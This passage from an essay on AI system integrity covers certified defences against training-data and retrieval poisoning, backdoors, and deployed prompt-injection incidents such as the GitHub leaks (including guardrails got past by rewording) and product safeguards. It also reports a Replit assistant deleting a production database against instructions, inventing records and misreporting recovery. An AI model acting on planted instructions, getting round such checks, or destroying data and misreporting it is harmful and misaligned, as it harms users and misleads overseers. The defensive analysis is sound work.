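where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one, and the brackets mean rounding down. Here n₁ − n₂ = 320. After 160 insertions, each side could have 460 votes. If spam wins ties, the decision withstands 160 inserted examples, and otherwise it withstands 159. Deleted examples count the same way. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different shard, so the certificate covers only half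 as many alterations.

This holds for any attack within the limit, even by someone who knows exactly how the system works. The classifiers can be neural networks that nobody understands. The only requirement is that the same shard always produces the same classifier, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples before training and fix the random numbers that training uses. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that the certificates also cover backdoors, if the attacker's trigger would not fool classifiers trained without the poison.

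The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each classifier learns from only a small part of the data. The table gives some of Levine and Feizi's results. The last column shows how many insertions or deletions the system could withstand and still classify at least half of the test images correctly.

| Task | Training images | Shards | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions withstood |
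|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | 50,000 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | 50,000 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |

Digits are so easy to recognise that a classifier can learn something useful from 20 examples, and voting makes up for much of its weakness. Photographs are harder, and dividing them into more shards made both the accuracy and the certificates worse. A certificate doesn't show that a decision is right, because the classifiers can agree by a large margin on a wrong answer. In that case, it guarantees that a few poisoned examples would not have changed the wrong answer.

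### Why language models don't use it

A certificate cannot exceed half the number of shards. To withstand the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study, a developer would need at least 500 shards, and even then all 500 models would have to give the same answer. Splitting the study's largest training set, 260 billion tokens, into 500 shards leaves 520 million tokens per shard. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, less than a quarter the size of the smallest GPT-2.

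Training might not take more computation in total, since the developer would still use each document only once. But such small models write badly, and larger ones would have too little text to learn from. The developer would also have to run 500 models for every token of a reply. Language models also often word the same answer differently, so large margins would be rare.

Better methods can recover some of the loss. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets each example contribute to several classifiers in a controlled way, which yields larger certificates. However, *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, no defence can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If that is true, partition voting with the most efficient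 learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and no defence could protect an ability that takes nearly all of the training data to learn.

Partition voting looks more practical for small classifiers that do one narrow task. For example, a developer could use it for the filter that screens an assistant's incoming email and leave the assistant's own model unchanged.

### Voting on retrieved documents

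Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents or the web for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's context. An attacker can influence the answer by planting one passage in those sources, without affecting the model's training. Labels on retrieved text limit what a planted passage can make the assistant do, but they don't ensure that the answer is correct.

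*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of separate votes to retrieved passages. This takes much less computation than dividing the training data, because one model can read all of the passages separately. The paper's system, RobustRAG, has the model answer the question once from each passage or small group of passages, and then combines the answers. On multiple-choice questions, it can choose the most common answer.

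Free-text answers are harder to combine because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. It discards keywords whose count is below a threshold, then has the model write a final answer from the remaining keywords, without the passages.

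Suppose someone asks for the highest mountain, one of ten passages is malicious, and a keyword is kept only if at least two answers contain it. Of the answers from the other nine passages, seven contain "Everest", one contains "Sagarmatha" (the mountain's Nepali name) and none contains "Fuji". The malicious passage can add at most one to each count, so "Everest" is always kept, "Fuji" never is, and the attacker controls only whether "Sagarmatha" is kept. The researchers run the model on both possible sets of keywords. If both final answers are right, no text in the malicious passage could have produced a wrong one.

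The other version combines the answers one token at a time. It adds up the probabilities the model gives each possible next token after reading each passage. A probability can't exceed 1, so one malicious passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten passages, one of them malicious. On 100 short-answer questions from the RealtimeQA dataset, the keyword version with Mistral 7B answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. It could certify 38% of the answers, while ordinary retrieval could certify none. On multiple-choice questions it certified 71%. Under prompt injection, the same version still answered 72% of the short-answer questions correctly, so the attacks did much less harm than the worst case the proof allows for. With Llama 2 7B, injections produced the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time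 under ordinary retrieval, 12% with the keyword version and 5% with the version that adds probabilities. RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

The method needs the useful honest passages to outnumber the malicious ones. When five of the ten passages were malicious, it could certify nothing. An attacker with several websites might supply that many on an obscure topic. Honest websites also copy from each other, so the same mistake can get several votes even without an attacker.

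The researchers also need to know the right answer to calculate a certificate, so they can report how many test questions were safe, but a user with a new question can't tell whether its answer would be certified. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer, and leave those that combine facts from several passages to future work. The biggest problem for an email assistant may be that often only one passage contains the answer, such as the one email that gives the time of a meeting, so no other passage can outvote it.

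### What signatures and proofs of computation certify

Cryptography can often help a developer find out where a document or model came from. In *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, an essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Ottenheimer point to two standards for checking provenance on the web, decentralized identifiers and verifiable credentials. Content credentials attach a signed record to a photograph or other file, showing how it was made and edited. Model signing is a similar method for files containing a model's parameters. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) list signed datasets as a defence against poisoning and signed model files as a defence against tampering after training.

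| Tool | What a successful check shows | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash in a dataset's index | The file is the same one that the publisher recorded | Somebody poisoned the file before the publisher recorded it |
| Signature on a document | The holder of a particular key signed exactly this text | The signer is lying or mistaken, or somebody stole the key |
| Content credentials | The signed history belongs to this file | The photographer staged the scene |
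| Signed model | The parameters are the ones that the signer released | The model already had a backdoor |
| Proof of training | A stated program turned stated data into these parameters | The data contained poison |

None of these checks shows that the content is true. *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, also on Schneier on Security, cites the Boeing 737 MAX, where faulty sensor data led an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly until the plane crashed. If the sensor had signed its readings, the signatures would have been valid. Comparing the readings with a second sensor's would have been more useful, and the essay recommends diverse sources as well as signatures.

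The dishonest company that trains the bank's loan classifier could sign it too, and the signature would correctly show where the classifier came from. A proof of computation would go further by letting the company convince the bank that it ran the agreed training program, without the bank repeating the training. This would expose a company that had added a component to check for hidden signatures. But the backdoors that survive full inspection change only the random numbers used in training, so the proof must cover those too. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could supply the numbers itself, or that several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one is honest.

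Producing such a proof takes much more work than the training itself. It also helps only when the bank knows what training it wants. If the bank relies on the company to choose the data and the method, a proof shows only that the company carried out its own choices. Somebody still has to examine the data and the method, just as somebody still has to examine the source code when using Wheeler's test for compilers.

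Signatures could make voting more useful by letting a developer group documents by source. Levine and Feizi's certificate holds only up to a certain number of poisoned examples, so it offers little protection if one attacker can publish thousands of them. If the developer put all of each signer's documents in the same shard, the limit would apply to the number of dishonest signers instead. But an attacker can create a thousand keys almost as easily as a thousand web pages, so the developer would also need a way to establish that different keys belong to different people.

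## What incidents and products show about deployed systems

Published incidents and company documents give some idea of what permissions companies give their assistants in practice, and whether anyone uses the kind of enforcement that Costa and colleagues tested. Benchmarks such as AgentDojo can't show either. Researchers have repeatedly got products to leak private data, often because the same agent could read strangers' text, read secrets and publish. Several companies now enforce rules outside the model, but much of this enforcement is optional or incomplete.

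### Three leaks through GitHub

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can usually open an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository, so an agent that handles issues reads text written by strangers. Many agents connect to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give agents tools.

In May 2025, Invariant Labs found that a malicious GitHub issue could lead a user's agent to leak data from the user's private repositories, according to BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025). The agent's mistake was to trust the issue. Checking the user's permissions would not have stopped the agent, because the user was allowed to read those repositories.

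About a year later, Microsoft's *Information-flow control* described a remedy. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, can now label what its MCP server returns, marking content from public repositories as public and untrusted and content from private ones as private and trusted. The agent's software can then refuse to post publicly once the agent has read both kinds. This changes the system's design rather than adding a filter, but it works only if the user turns the labels on and the agent's software acts on them.

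A second attack, CamoLeak, took data from private repositories through Copilot Chat, GitHub's assistant for questions about code. The chat displayed images, and their traffic looked normal because it passed through GitHub's own servers. GitHub stopped displaying images in the chat, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories*. An injected prompt cannot turn images back on, however it is worded, so this fix, too, is more than a filter. But it blocked only one route for taking data out, and it did not make the model less likely to follow instructions planted by an outsider.

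The third case, GitLost, involved GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product launched in 2026 in which an agent handles routine repository tasks. Noma Security tested a workflow that started whenever an issue was assigned. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that the agent read the issue, could post a comment in reply, and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma planted instructions in a public issue, and the agent published a file from a private repository in a comment. Nobody had to approve the comment, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). GitHub had guardrails against such leaks, but a small change of wording got past them.

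GitHub had also published sensible principles for the product four months earlier, in *Under the hood* (2026). They include keeping secrets away from agents and checking everything an agent wants to write. The checks remove passwords and similar secrets from the output, but they can easily let through an ordinary project file, which need not contain anything that looks like a secret.

Forkast reports that GitHub responded to GitLost by updating its documentation, without issuing a security advisory. The update leaves users to choose safer settings, and it neither adds a filter nor changes the design. Noma's researchers are too pessimistic in saying that no change to the code can fix the flaw, a claim reported in The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. Perhaps no code can stop the model from obeying a cleverly worded issue, but a program could refuse to publish a comment from an agent that has read a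 private repository. FIDES enforces rules of this kind.

In all three cases, the known attackers were researchers. GitHub's public issues make it unusually easy to test, so these cases don't show that it is worse than its competitors.

### Failures in the software around the model

The proofs about enforced systems assume that the enforcing software works. Some recent flaws broke that assumption, and exploiting them did not require tricking the model. In July 2026, Manifold Security reported that any other extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read the user's email, documents and calendar. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the assistant accepted a click as the user's consent without checking that the user had made it. A user who had allowed Claude to act without asking would see no sign of this.

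Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes two more such flaws, in coding agents. OpenAI's Codex ran in a sandbox, a restricted environment, but Codex's output could redefine its boundary. Anderson's definition of a reference monitor requires that the programs it controls cannot alter it, so this sandbox did not qualify.

Cursor ran certain harmless commands without asking the user. An attacker could alter the environment and change what those commands did. A policy that checks only the name of a command can therefore approve the wrong action. Engineers know how to repair faults like these, but not the model's tendency to follow strangers' instructions. Such faults will keep appearing while companies release new versions every few days or even hours.

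The same article describes real attacks on the tools that agents use. The publisher of postmark-mcp, a package that connects agents to an email service, released 15 clean versions and then one with an added line of code that stole data. A signature would not have exposed the attack, because the same publisher released every version. In March 2026, attackers used a stolen publishing credential to release two corrupted versions of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks rely on. People and automated systems downloaded it nearly 47,000 times in three hours. Either package could have compromised the integrity of an agent that had never read a malicious email. Qu and colleagues' requirement that tools do only what they declare is aimed at this problem.

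A deployed system can cause damage without an attacker. In 2025, a programming assistant from Replit deleted a production database even though its user had told it to change nothing. It also invented thousands of records and wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. The assistant had permission to delete the database, so an attacker could have caused the same damage through prompt injection.

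### How often strangers try

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive of billions of public web pages. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers searched for known patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives, which were common because articles about prompt injection contain examples of it. The remaining injections included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away or influence search results, and some malicious instructions.

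Google's researchers found that malicious prompt injections on the web increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. They also found that most of the attempts were crude, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Several websites contained instructions for agents to delete all the files on the user's computer, but the researchers thought this was unlikely to work. The relative increase doesn't show how many pages are malicious or how many agents followed their instructions.

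Google's search also left out the places where a serious attacker might prefer to work. It did not cover social media, which Google reserved for another study, or private email, which an archive of public pages does not contain. Someone who wants one company's files can send that company one message without publishing anything. A search for known patterns will also miss new ones. On the other hand, agents may never read some of the malicious pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a site's owner and its ordinary contributors can plant instructions too, so even a page on a reputable site may contain one.

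Incident databases have different gaps. In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk to applications built on language models. It gave practitioners' votes about 75% of the weight and incidents about 25%. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had counted only incidents. The dataset contained 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to Cyber Security News.

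OWASP says few clean examples of injection reach a public database because companies fight it hard. If so, the low count is partly evidence that defences work. It could also mean that few criminals have tried, that victims don't notice, or that companies don't report what they find. GitLost received no entry in the main public catalogue of software flaws, so anyone who counts those entries will miss it. The dataset can't distinguish between these explanations.

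Misinformation, by contrast, was among the most common risks in the incident data. An assistant that confidently gives a false answer fails at integrity in Schneier's broad sense, whether or not an outsider influenced it. The data include more reports of such failures than of injections, though perhaps only because they are easier to notice.

An earlier OWASP report, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, published in June 2026, links injection to six of its ten categories of risk for agents. Help Net Security's headline claim that injection drives most failures in production doesn't follow from this, because a category can contain many incidents or hardly any. The report also found 57 security advisories for n8n, a tool for automating work, and 22 for Claude Code. Those counts depend on how closely people examine a product and how openly its developers report flaws, as well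 as on how many flaws it has.

### What companies enforce outside the model

| Product | What ordinary software enforces | What a model or person must still judge | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Hides content from people the project doesn't trust | Which strangers' content to let through | On by default for public repositories |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Blocks tool calls whose labels break a policy | How to label data, and whether to approve exceptions | Optional and experimental |
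| Chrome's agent | Limits the web addresses a model can generate, and asks before opening listed sensitive sites | Whether an action or website fits the user's task | Part of Chrome's agent |
| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | Turns off features that could send data out | Whether to believe what a page or file claims | Optional |
| Claude Code | Restricts files and network access in a sandbox | Whether to approve a command | Sandbox optional |

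GitHub's filter is probably the clearest example of enforced integrity in a widely available product. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a small reference monitor that compares labels and removes content below a chosen level before it reaches the model. The highest level is for changes that have become part of the project, and the next includes comments and issues from its owners, members and collaborators. Content from occasional contributors ranks lower, and content from people with no history in the project ranks lower still.

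This is the strict rule for reading that Biba wrote almost 50 years ago. According to GitHub's documentation, the default minimum in public repositories is the second-highest level. A stranger's issue falls below that level, so the filter should stop an attack like GitLost if the filter is on and covers the route by which the issue reaches the agent. At least one of these conditions must not have been met in Noma's test.

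The filter has the same drawback as Biba's rule, since an agent that never sees strangers' issues can't answer their bug reports. GitHub Next therefore suggests a lower minimum level for agents that sort incoming issues. A maintainer can also raise an issue's level by attaching a chosen label or, if the project allows it, by giving it a thumbs-up. This is endorsement in Clark and Wilson's sense, but a thumbs-up is a risky way to do it because people use it to show agreement, often after skimming a comment, and may forget that they are also telling an agent to trust the text.

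By default, the project applies no minimum in private repositories and treats everything there as coming from a trusted person. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint into one, the agent will treat the customer's words as the employee's. GitHub Next also acknowledges that the system tracks where private data goes but does not yet stop it from leaking, which is what happened in GitLost.

Microsoft has gone further in letting agents read untrusted text and then limiting what they do. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. In the example, a malicious issue tricks the model into reading a file of passwords. FIDES labels the file private, which makes the whole context private, and then blocks the agent from posting a public comment. A separate rule stops the agent from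 changing files after it has read the issue. Developers need both rules, because one that protects only secrets would still let a stranger dictate a public comment.

Once developers switch the system on, it uses FIDES's hidden variables and quarantined model by default. But if a developer forgets to label a tool, the system treats that tool's results as trusted and public, so a stranger's text can get through without warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether to reverse this default for unlabelled tools. Reversing it would be safer but would block more legitimate work until developers had labelled all their tools.

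Labelling takes effort. For each tool that doesn't supply its own labels, Microsoft's experimental gateway needs a description of the tool's output, a function that carries labels through it and a policy. Microsoft and GitHub have also put a version of the system into Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent. This version is off by default and covers only some of GitHub's tools.

Chrome relies more on models. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planning model that reads web pages and proposes each action. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives information about the action but not the page itself, so instructions on a malicious page can't reach it directly. This partly answers Raghavan and Schneier's worry that whatever fools one model will fool the other. But the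 planner has read the page, and a payment to the wrong account can look just like the one the user wanted.

Chrome also limits which websites the agent may use for a task, but a model decides which sites are relevant. The full design has one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Chrome's first version tracked only the second list. Ordinary software handles some other safeguards, such as asking the user before the agent opens a site on a list of banks and medical services.

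Parker wrote in December 2025 that the agent "will try to pause" for purchases and messages. By August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described Chrome as requiring human approval before any high-stakes action. That is a stronger promise, but something still has to recognise which actions are high-stakes, which is hard to do with fixed rules on an unfamiliar website.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode mostly protects confidentiality. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the mode restricts browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off features such as Agent Mode and file downloads. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June. A prompt injection in a stored page can still distort ChatGPT's answer, but has fewer ways to send out the user's data. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode,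 and those who choose it give up much of what makes an agent useful.

Claude Code asks for permission before it runs commands, unless the user chooses a setting such as auto mode. In its optional sandbox, the operating system restricts the files and network connections the agent can use. These controls protect only the people who use them. VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* describes a case from April 2026 in which a code review tool ran Claude without strict limits, in a process that could read access keys. The tool put the title of a proposed change directly into the prompt, so anyone who could propose a change could give Claude instructions. Anthropic confirmed the flaw and rated it critical.

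### Whether anyone has adopted CaMeL

In a sponsored SC Media article, an author at the security company Sophos claims that no mainstream agent framework has adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern, and names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub's Copilot agent and Gemini CLI. The article appeared no earlier than April 2026, and Microsoft's announcement in May makes the claim wrong or out of date for the dual-LLM pattern. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a mainstream toolkit, has an optional security module that includes a quarantined model without tools.

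The claim about CaMeL depends on what counts as adopting it. The article describes CaMeL as a design in which a model proposes actions and an ordinary program decides whether to carry them out. Agent Framework fits that description. But CaMeL also fixes its plan before any untrusted data arrives, and none of the products in the table does this. Google says CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's critic, yet Chrome's planner reads each page before choosing the next action, which is what CaMeL was designed to avoid.

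So the article describes the systems people use more accurately than the systems they could use. A developer can now build an agent with enforced labels fairly easily, but someone who installs a popular programming agent and keeps its default settings probably won't get enforced labels.

### Rules that assume the model will fail

Many developers rely on simpler rules. An agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. A single injection can then make the agent find the data and send it out. The agent in GitLost had all three. If it had been unable to read private repositories or to post in public, it could not have leaked the file.

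Meta's Agents Rule of Two allows an agent at most two of three abilities without human approval: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or data, and changing things outside itself. The third is broader than Willison's third item, which covers only communication. This matters for integrity because a stranger who gets an agent to delete files does harm even without learning anything.

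Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and Amazon Web Services (AWS). The guidance's central rule is that "the model is never the control". Software should refuse every tool call that a policy doesn't explicitly allow, and people should approve any high-impact action, however confident the system is. The guidance also recommends that an agent be able to retrieve only what its user can. This last measure is sensible, but it would not have prevented the leak that Invariant Labs found, because the user was authorised to read the private repositories.

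Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security who contributes to OWASP, argues that the trifecta and the Rule of Two help limit damage but are not complete defences. In a talk reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, he said that attacks can work when an agent has only two of the three properties. For example, an agent that reads customers' comments and updates a public help page has no private data, so the Rule of Two allows it to run unsupervised, but a stranger could still get it to publish false instructions. An agent that reads private accounts and strangers' emails, but can only report to its user, could still recommend a dishonest supplier.

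The usual reply is that, for now, developers can guarantee only that damage is limited. OWASP advises them to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's defences, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go. The SC Media article compares this to corporate security, where companies stopped trying to keep out all malicious software and began to plan for intrusions. The evidence from proofs and benchmarks supports the reply for prohibited actions.

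But the guarantee covers only the actions that somebody thought to prohibit, and GitLost used only actions that the workflow's owner had allowed. For permitted actions that go wrong, SANS and AWS recommend backups that the agent's credentials cannot reach and logs that nobody can alter. Such a backup lets an owner recover a database that an agent has deleted, but it can't make a published file private again, and it helps with a false summary only if somebody notices that the summary is false.
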